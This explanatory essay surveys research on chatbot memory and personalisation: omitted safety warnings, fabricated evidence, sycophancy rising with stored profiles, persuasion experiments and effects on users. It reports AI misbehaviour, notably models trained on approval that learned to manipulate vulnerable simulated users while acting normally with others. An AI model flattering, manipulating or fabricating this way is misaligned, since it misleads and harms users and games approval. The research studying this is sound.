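Ana always makes the same kind of choice on her film service, but she may ask a chatbot for help with a tax form, a poem and a rash in one afternoon.

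Suppose Ana asks 80 quick factual questions and 20 questions about history. She wants short answers to 90% of the factual questions but only 20% of the history questions. If the chatbot always gives short answers, it gets the length wrong 8 times for the factual questions and 16 times for history, or 24 times in total. With a separate rule to give longer answers about history, it would make 4 mistakes there and 12 in total. But it would have only 20 examples to learn that rule from, and it would first have to recognise history as a different task.

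Applying a preference too widely can cause worse problems than answers of the wrong length. In one of Cahyono's scenarios, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and the answer should warn about carbon monoxide. Across all the scenarios, the five models left out at least one critical point in 4–16% of answers with neutral memory. With a stored preference for short answers, this rose to 12–64%, and 78–96% of those incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The answers could have been short without these omissions, since the model with the highest omission rate fit a safety warning about the generator into a 23-word answer.

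The models also turned a passing remark into a general trait. When a user mentioned in an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms, the models recorded this in 78–100% of cases. Their later answers left out critical information 3–14 percentage points more often than with neutral memory, but part of this increase came from having any earlier chat. Only one model showed a clear increase compared with the same chat without the remark.

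Language models with memory can personalise replies even when a question has nothing to do with the user. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) scored replies to such questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for less unnecessary personalisation. In the detailed results, which cover four models, scores were above 99 without memory. They fell to 69–78 when the software just retrieved old passages, and to 25–48 with more elaborate memory systems. The software often retrieved memories with little connection to the question instead of retrieving nothing. These models were older than most of Cahyono's, so current ones may do better.

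Some preferences should carry over from one conversation to another. Yang and Liu (2026), in *ProcessPrefBench*, give the example of a user who told an assistant to analyse a product by looking at who uses it and how, not at market shares. Six weeks later, the user asked about a different product without repeating the instruction. Yang and Liu collected 66 cases like this from two people and scored three models from 0 to 2 on how well they followed the earlier preference. Including the old conversation raised the average score by 0.20, and including a summary of the preference raised it by 0.24. But the share of answers with fabricated evidence rose from 5.8% to about 10%. In the examples they describe, the model invented the kind of specific evidence the user had asked for earlier. Because they chose only cases where the preference applied, the test can't show whether a model would ignore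 a preference that didn't apply.

*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of activities. Forty-two people kept daily logs for four to six weeks, and the researchers added a similar number of invented events. Language models then predicted each person's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about eight areas of life. With the full record, the best model got 55% right, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers also tested transfer between areas by removing the events from one area or keeping only those, and they describe it as uneven and sometimes noisy.

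Language models can still misapply a preference when the user has said when it applies. In some of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, the user accepted a proposal only for a particular situation. The models, tested with various memory systems, acted correctly both inside and outside that situation in at most 43% of cases. Cahyono had models list the essential points before they received the user's profile, and only then simplify the answer. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than an instruction not to leave out anything important.

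### What users can put into words

Chatbots also have an advantage over most recommenders because users can explain what they want. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies with a full sentence, and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The paper's training method adds the complaint to the context and recalculates the probability of each token in the original reply. It discourages tokens that have become less likely and reinforces those that have become more likely. If a token's probability falls from 50% to 5%, its score is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. A thumbs-down on the same reply wouldn't show which part was wrong.

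Such comments are still difficult to learn from. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used follow-up messages from real chat logs to train models. Using what people said in addition to whether they were satisfied helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Written preferences can also move between systems more easily than a recommender's numbers, which have meaning only within the model that produced them. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) used summaries of people's preferences in conversation to improve news recommendations for the same people. A user could read and correct such a summary before another company's system used it.

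The two kinds of system are also becoming more alike, for example in generative recommenders. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests recommendation and personalised chat together, using large records of people's engagement. Kiyohara and colleagues simulated a film service that writes its own descriptions. Such a service combines both problems, because ordinary collaborative filtering can help it choose a film for Ana but not word the description.

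## Does remembering a user make a language model agree with them more?

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering someone who needed correction or a qualification. To measure it, researchers have to know when agreement was wrong, not only how often a model agrees. Suppose Ana tells her chatbot that she sent a colleague a sharp email, and asks whether she was wrong. The chatbot may be right to take her side if the colleague had just deleted a week of her work, but it should tell her that she overreacted if he had only asked her to check a date.

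*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correction. The study used 3,298 generated messages from invented users, with the claim in each labelled in advance, for example as false, contested or impossible to verify. A language model then graded each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. In a check on 299 replies, the grader matched the majority of three researchers 92% of the time.

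### Advice after two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used a crowd's verdict instead. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five language models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. In every post they chose, the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong, so a mildly critical reply didn't count.

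The models answered without any context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile that a language model had condensed from those conversations:

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's conversations (percentage points) | Change with a memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
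| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Gemini's rate rose from 30% to about 75% with a profile. In three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from, possibly because it came with an instruction to personalise the reply.

The effect of the conversations may have little to do with the students themselves, because chats of the same length that contained nothing about the user also raised the rate, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The Llama results are less reliable, because 38% of the students' conversations and 55% of the unrelated ones made the model write nonsense, and the researchers had to exclude them.

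Jain and colleagues also studied whether models slant information towards a user's views. The students rated how closely short explanations of government policies reflected their own politics. Adding a student's conversations made no significant difference on average, but the better a model could guess a student's politics, the more closely its explanations reflected them. For personal advice, how well the model understood the student's personality made no significant difference.

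### A profile that fits the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on the same messages with different personal context. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the right user directly before the message raised the average rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, an increase of about a third from roughly 22% without any context. The rate rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

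A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models weren't simply reacting to having a profile. Without a profile, long conversations with an invented user still raised the rate by about 2 points, even when they came from a different user. A conversation of the same length about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points. Personal conversation may therefore make models slightly more agreeable, whoever it is about.

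The profile's position also mattered. When 32,000 tokens of mathematics and science separated the profile from the message, the rate was only 2.42 points higher than with no context.

These effects are much smaller than most of those Jain and colleagues found for memory profiles, but the tests differed. All ten Reddit requests invited the model to take the user's side, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues also covered factual claims, users' opinions of their own work and beliefs about AI. Because they generated each message to suit its invented user, their result shows how sensitive models are to a profile that fits the message, but not how often memory makes models agree more in everyday use.

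### What the notes leave out

Suppose Ana says it's fine to read a friend's private messages if you are worried about that friend, and the chatbot objects. If the memory system saves her opinion but not the objection, a later reply will start from a one-sided record.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. The model then answered a related multiple-choice question. The researchers counted only the questions that the model got right without any context, and measured how often it switched to the answer that fitted the user's misconception. These were the results for GPT-5.2:

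| What the model received | Switched on moral questions | Switched on science and medical questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| The full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

Deferring to someone's moral views isn't always a mistake, but these questions came from a collection that had excluded controversial norms. Each question had two possible answers, and with Mem0's notes the model chose the right one 56% of the time, little better than guessing.

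Much of the problem seems to arise because the notes leave out what the assistant said. When the simulated assistant criticised the user's view instead of supporting it, the switching rate on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which tends to keep the assistant's statements. With Mem0, it fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. If the user then accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%, because the correction now came from the user.

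How the prompt presents a conversation also matters. In a separate comparison, models switched their answers on 12.6% of the moral questions when they got the conversation with a minimal prompt, and on 21.4% when the prompt presented the same conversation as memories. They switched on 31.2% when given actual notes presented as memories.

### Irrelevant memories and narrower advice

Several benchmarks test for excessive personalisation more broadly, but their headline figures can't be compared directly. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median model failed 97% of its sycophancy tests and 53% of its tests for using memories from an unrelated part of the user's life. The researchers found these cases with a search program that repeatedly varied memories and questions to make models fail, and they kept the cases that also made other models fail.

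Each model also had three attempts at each case, and the case was counted as failed if any of the three replies was bad. If each reply had an independent 70% chance of being bad, a model would fail 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, of the cases. A 97% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that 97% of ordinary replies with memory are sycophantic. The benchmark is still useful for comparing models, since GPT-5.2 failed only 4% of the tests for unrelated memories while one version of Qwen3 failed 91%.

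In OP-Bench, Hu and colleagues' test of unnecessary personalisation, overall scores were 26–61% lower with memory than without. But less than a quarter of the test items concern sycophancy, and more than half check whether a model gives similar replies to different questions. In the detailed results for four models, the score for resisting a user's false factual claims fell from 81–92 without memory to 38–62 with it.

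Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with a user profile, retrieved conversations or both. With both, average scores were lower than without personal context by 45.9 points out of 100 for avoiding irrelevant personal details and by 61.7 points for resisting sycophancy. Models without personal context score nearly perfectly on the first measure because they have no personal details to misuse. The sycophancy score mostly measures how far a reply moves from a generic one towards the user's preferences, so some of this change may be welcome.

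The effect on correctness was much smaller. When Wang and colleagues added a profile to standard questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, accuracy fell by at most 4.3 percentage points. A model that mentions Ana's job while solving an equation loses points for irrelevance but can still solve it correctly.

They also measured whether personalisation narrows advice. They put 100 open-ended questions to models on behalf of 50 invented people and collected about 20 suggestions per question. A language model marked which would be useful to each person. Replies without personal context included 81% of the useful suggestions on average, while replies with a profile and retrieved conversations included 40%.

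A shorter list can be more helpful, and people's ratings of usefulness did not fall in proportion to these changes. But the useful suggestions that the models left out varied with characteristics such as gender, age and physical health, often in line with stereotypes. Users could not easily notice this, because they don't see what a chatbot would have suggested to someone else.

### From one reply to the next

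In almost all of these tests, the researchers fix the context, the model replies once, and the test ends. Even the students in the study by Jain and colleagues never responded to the advice that the researchers measured. A feedback loop would require a reply to affect what the user says or what the system stores, and that change to affect a later reply.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested the part of this loop that involves memory. They used Hermes and OpenClaw, two assistants that write their own notes, each with 16 language models. In one example, a user insists that discarding belongings is never correct and asks for a method of keeping everything. The assistant saves this as the user's preferred method. The researchers then delete the conversation but leave the notes, and ask in a new chat for a guide to help a client get rid of clutter.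 The guide tells the client to catalogue every item.

Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the assistant had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. The assistants decided what to save, so they may have saved claims they were already more likely to accept. But when the researchers strongly instructed one model not to save claims, its failure rate fell to the level of runs with no saved note. This suggests that the notes caused at least part of the difference.

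In 38.8% of runs, the saved note stated the claim with more authority than the user had given it, so a passing opinion could later appear as a settled rule. Newer models did much better overall. With Hermes, the failure rate was 71% for GPT-5.5 and 15% for GPT-6 Sol. But even among newer models, the rate more than doubled when the assistant had saved the claim.

Mao and colleagues wrote the user's messages in advance, so their experiment leaves out how users react to the model's replies. Simulated users may be a poor substitute, because Kirk and colleagues found that conversations with real people developed differently from those with a language model simulating users.

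*Tailored to you* (2026) studied real people over repeated sessions with a chatbot, so their reactions could affect what happened next. Participants found its replies about equally appropriate with and without memory, and this didn't change over time. They rated the chatbot as more competent with each session, whether or not it remembered them. These ratings can't show whether the model became more sycophantic, because someone who enjoys unwarranted agreement may well consider it appropriate.

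None of these studies tested the whole loop. To do that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to chatbots with or without memory for months, and regularly ask both chatbots questions with known answers.

### Training on approval

A company can create another loop by training the shared model on users' reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings. In 2024, Williams and others trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. This resembles user tampering in recommenders, except that the language models wrote the manipulative content themselves.

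In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Tolety, Mika and colleagues, in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, attribute this to training that gave too much weight to pleasing users. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check. People in a small live test had seemed to like the new version. OpenAI also said that memory could worsen the problem in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

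Tolety and colleagues argue that maximising personalisation with current methods will almost inevitably make models sycophantic. Later evidence is more mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of people's choices between replies. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values.

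People often, but not always, preferred agreement when it was appropriate. When users made moral claims that the grader considered wrong, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. What a model learns from human choices therefore depends on whose choices the company collects and what it asks those people to judge. Preference fine-tuning increased sycophancy in PRISM-X.

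Developers can also have another language model grade replies during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for desirable qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. Its rules for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 qualities, the researchers then trained a small model under rules that promoted the quality and under rules that promoted its opposite.

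After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the first set of rules and 36.9% under the second. The difference grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 at the end. The researchers had chosen qualities because they were likely to have this effect. When they chose 20 qualities at random, some rules increased agreement and others reduced it.

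### Reducing sycophancy without losing useful memories

One way to prevent misuse of memories is to retrieve fewer of them. Pulipaka and colleagues tried including only memories whose text was sufficiently similar to the question. Raising the required similarity from 0 to 60% reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% and eliminated the use of unrelated memories. But failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, so the system had almost stopped personalising. When a language model chose the memories instead, failures to use helpful ones rose only from 19% to 27%. This reduced the use of unrelated memories from 50% to 31% but hardly affected sycophancy.

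This makes sense because a memory can be relevant and still encourage agreement. If Ana asks whether an investment is safe, her belief that it can't lose money is relevant to the question. The chatbot should take the belief into account, perhaps by explaining why it is wrong, without treating it as evidence.

Wang and colleagues had models consider, before answering, whether they needed the personal information. This nearly eliminated irrelevant details from some models' answers but helped less with the other problems. GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose from 20 to 48, compared with 99.5 without personal context. The share of useful suggestions it included rose only from 39% to 45%, compared with 87% without personal context.

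Changing what the notes contain worked better in the tests by Bensal and colleagues. They compared three changes to Mem0, and used a separate test to check whether the model could still recall facts from long conversations:

| Method | Switched on moral questions | Correct answers on the recall test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary Mem0 notes | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Notes with a warning that they may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
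| Notes that also draw on the assistant's replies | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Prose summaries of both sides of the conversation | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The last two methods reduced sycophancy without making recall worse, so the problem isn't an unavoidable result of memory. Neither is ready for use, though. To make Mem0 draw on the assistant's replies, the researchers labelled them as the user's, and the resulting notes often recorded both the misconception and its correction as the user's views. The summaries had no way to replace old information, so contradictions would probably build up over months of use.

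Hu and colleagues tested methods that filter or condense memories after retrieval and found a clearer trade-off. With GPT-4o-mini, some methods improved scores for avoiding excessive personalisation by up to 20% but reduced performance on a memory test by up to 8.5%. Methods that preserved memory performance improved the personalisation scores by at most 6.7%.

Users can also correct a chatbot themselves. Mao and colleagues found that editing the saved note worked better than correcting the assistant in conversation, but the benefit was modest. In follow-up chats on the same subject, editing reduced the failure rate from 36.3% to 30.3% with Hermes and from 37.9% to 31.6% with OpenClaw. Editing also depends on Ana noticing that the note is wrong, which is least likely when it records something she believes.

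## Does a personalised language model change the person using it?

Suppose that after a month of using a chatbot with memory, Ana asks it about arguments with her sister and asks her friends less often. The memory may have caused this change, but she might have grown just as used to a chatbot without memory, or her sister may have become harder to deal with. Researchers isolate the effect of memory by randomly assigning people to the same chatbot with or without it. To measure the effect of using a chatbot at all, they also need a group that doesn't use one.

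### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* describes a trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Google DeepMind researchers ran the trial. Everyone first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, values, work, hobbies and life events. The control group's chatbot had no information about them. The memory group's chatbot received a summary of their earlier conversations, which the researchers updated after each day. The survey group's chatbot received a profile based on the questionnaire.

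After each conversation, participants chose one of seven diagrams to show how close they felt to the chatbot. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first session to the last. It averaged 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.22 in the survey group. These differences are well within the margin of error of about ±0.25 points. Participants had noticed the personalisation, since they rated it 0.8 points higher for the memory chatbot and 0.9 points higher for the survey chatbot than for the control, on a seven-point scale.

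It is less clear why closeness rose. All the participants used a chatbot, so there was no group without one to compare them with. The topic also changed each day, from the foundations of a healthy relationship on the first day to a time when someone had hurt the participant on the fourth, which may explain some of the rise.

The researchers preregistered their main outcomes, committing to test them before collecting the data. Personalisation had no significant effect on closeness, on how intimate people considered their conversations, or on whether they regretted sharing information. It also didn't make people accept more impossible suggestions from the chatbot when thinking of uses for a paperclip.

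Comfort with asking other people for advice was the exception. Relative to their comfort with asking a chatbot, the survey group ended up more comfortable asking experts than the control group was. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a human adviser. They didn't test this explanation, and they had changed their planned analysis of this outcome.

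Other differences appeared in exploratory analyses, which the researchers did not correct for the number of tests:

| Exploratory outcome | Memory compared with control | Survey compared with control |
|---|---:|---:|
| Willingness to act on the chatbot's advice after the first session (1 to 7) | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| Plausible paperclip suggestions accepted from the chatbot | +0.48 | Not significant |
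| Agreement that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | −0.22 | −0.15 |

The wording of the instructions on how to personalise may explain most of the drop in the first row, rather than a reaction against a chatbot that knows too much. The memory and survey groups' chatbots had the same instructions, and the memory group's chatbot had no memories yet in the first session. Willingness to act on advice then rose in every group, and fastest in the survey group.

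People also revealed more personal information as the week went on. A language model counted the separate pieces of information in their messages, and the count rose by 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. However, the difference between the groups' average counts over the whole week fell just short of statistical significance. The memory group did not report more intimate conversations, so people may not notice that they are disclosing more. If the faster rise in the memory group holds up, it would contribute to a feedback loop, because people would gradually give a chatbot with memory more to remember.

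### A month with a friendlier chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial that varied a chatbot's memory and friendliness separately. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

To control how friendly the chatbot was, they changed the model's internal calculations:

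h′ = h + λv

Here h is the list of numbers that a middle layer of the model computes for a token. The steering vector, v, is a list of the same length, trained to make friendly, relationship-seeking replies more likely. With λ at 1, the model's replies included jokes, expressions of emotion and claims to have had experiences of its own, while at −1 they were cold and formal. The researchers preferred this method to written instructions because users could not easily get the model to drop its assigned style.

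They assigned each person at random to one of five values of λ, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory. Because they assigned memory independently of the other two, comparing everyone who had it with everyone who didn't gives its average effect across all the styles and topics. These are the effects in points on scales from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Friendly instead of cold | Emotional instead of political topics | Memory instead of none |
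|---|---:|---:|---:|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Not significant | Not significant |
| How helpful it was | Not significant | −4.3 | Not significant |
| Whether it seemed more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | +11.0 | +5.4 | +4.5 |

Memory had no significant effect on wellbeing, anxiety, depression or loneliness either. Its small effect on seeing the chatbot as a friend, three points out of 100, doesn't contradict the result for closeness in *Tailored to you*. An effect of that size corresponds to about 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, which is too small for the DeepMind trial to have detected reliably.

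Again, people could tell that the chatbot had memory. They rated how well it seemed to remember them at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. But even among people whose chatbots had no memory, those with friendly ones rated them 13 points higher for personalisation. If Ana feels that her chatbot knows her, its friendliness may be part of the reason.

The effects of friendliness changed over the month. In the first session, people found friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. People also became sadder each week about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with friendly chatbots. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

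Friendly chatbots also made people 5.8 points more likely to say they would seek companionship from AI in future. This is the clearest evidence in these trials of an induced preference shift, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random and adjusted for people's initial intentions. However, a stated intention may not predict what people do, and the shift came from the chatbot's style, which was the same for everyone assigned to it. In a separate study, people who used a chatbot only once showed no significant effect a month later.

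A company that chose a chatbot's style from people's first impressions would overestimate how much they would like a friendly one after a month. PRISM-X has this limitation because its participants had only a few conversations with each model.

### Does tailoring make political arguments more persuasive?

A model could also use what it knows about Ana to change her mind on purpose. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model that tried to persuade them, and rated the statements again.

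The researchers personalised the arguments in three ways. They put the person's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that included personal information, or used a reward model that was given this information to choose the most persuasive of several replies. The second and third methods also used details such as age, education and political party. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

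The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, and personalisation contributed little of that. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions 2.3 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive. That instruction also made some models less accurate. The share of accurate claims by one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%.

The effect of personalisation was small, perhaps partly because a model can adapt to what someone says in any conversation. If Ana tells a model that she opposes a new road because of the noise, it can address that concern without a profile. The comparison therefore measures only what information from outside the conversation adds, not the whole value of responding to the individual. Conversations were at least 41% more persuasive than written messages that were the same for everyone.

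In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) seemed to find a much larger effect. They had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent's side were 81.2% higher when they debated GPT-4 with these facts than when they debated a person without them. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher than with that same human opponent, but this difference was not statistically significant.

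Both figures compare GPT-4 with a person, so neither alone measures the effect of personalisation. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates that effect and gives 1.812/1.219, or about 1.49 times the odds. The original article reported this difference as significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error. The corrected increase in the odds is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero (−2.9% to 127.6%).

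If half of the people who debated the ordinary version ended up agreeing with its side, the corrected estimate implies that about 60% would agree with the personalised version, with an interval from 49% to 69%. The experiment is therefore compatible with a large benefit from personalisation or none at all, and it doesn't conflict with the far more precise result from Hackenburg and colleagues. The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left it little opportunity to gather information about the person during the debate.

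In the first experiments in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3 to write pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for enthusiastic extraverts and one for quiet, reserved people. Participants said which advertisement in each pair was more effective. Extraverts tended to choose the one for extraverts, and the researchers found similar patterns for some other traits but not for agreeableness.

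Comparing a tailored message with a mismatched one can exaggerate the benefit of tailoring. If Ana would rate an advertisement for people like her at 7, a general one at 6.8 and one for her opposite at 5, the tailored advertisement scores 2 points higher than the mismatched one but only 0.2 higher than the general one. People can also consider a message persuasive without being persuaded by it. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) also relied on people's ratings of how persuasive political advertisements were.

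In a preregistered experiment, Matz and colleagues showed each participant only one iPhone advertisement and one political speech about the climate. People still rated messages that matched their personality or politics as more effective. But matching had no significant effect on how much they said they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can influence someone just by agreeing too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on this with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from a Reddit post whose writer other users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported or criticised the writer's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict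 from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These are the effects of the sycophantic replies on seven-point scales:

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imagined conflict, with friendly or machine-like replies | +2.07 | −1.34 |
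| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the style of the replies nor the label significantly changed these results. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already formed opinions about them and knew details that the chatbot didn't have.

The table has no group that went without advice, so some of the difference may come from the critical replies making people feel more at fault. The researchers also had no independent verdict on who was in the wrong in the real conflicts. An apology isn't always the right response, but a chatbot that supports people whatever they did serves them poorly when they ask for advice.

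An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports an exploratory analysis of how this might happen. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view. Even so, participants rated its replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

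These chatbots weren't personalised, since each took the same approach with everyone, but the results are relevant because memory can make some models more sycophantic. Suppose memory turned 7% of replies from critical to sycophantic, roughly the increase in inappropriate agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when a profile fitted the message. If each such reply made someone feel 1.03 points more in the right, the average change would be only 0.07 points, which an experiment with a few hundred people per group would probably miss. But the whole effect would be on the people who got the sycophantic replies, and a chatbot that stored their view of the conflict could repeat it.

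Making a model friendlier can also make it more sycophantic. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steering vector, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. Their trial used a narrower range of λ, but some of the effects of friendly chatbots may still have come from their greater tendency to agree.

*Tailored to you* cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and others in which people who talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites a 2026 study by Ibrahim and others in which repeated exposure to sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with human interaction.

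Suggestions can influence people even when they haven't asked for advice. In a 2023 experiment, Jakesch and others asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. The suggestions weren't personalised, but if an assistant with memory learned a user's opinions from a post written this way, it would record views it had helped to shape.

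### Influence from a memory that keeps growing

The DeepMind trial lasted five days, which is too short to show whether the effects of memory build up. Closeness rose by 0.03 points more per session with memory than without. This difference was not significant, but the true difference could have been as large as 0.09 points. If a difference of that size continued, the two groups would be almost two points apart after another 20 sessions. The month-long trial is some evidence against such a build-up. Memory's effect on whether people saw the chatbot as a friend was already present after the first week and did not change significantly afterwards.

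But even the people in that trial spent at most about three and a half hours talking to the chatbot. They also chose from set lists of political topics or emotional topics, such as health, careers and relationships, so the chatbot's memory probably covered less of their lives than it would if they used it for everything. The persuasion experiments followed people for at most a month, after which 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect on opinions remained. But people hadn't kept talking to the model while it built up a record of what they had said.

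None of these experiments followed people's preferences for months while a chatbot's memory of them grew. Suppose Ana's chatbot recommends short walking holidays after she enjoys one, and two years later she no longer considers any other kind. To find out whether memory contributed, researchers would need the same kind of long randomised trial as for recommenders, with memory turned on for only some participants. Turning memory off after two years would be a poor test because its influence might persist, as that of X's algorithm did.
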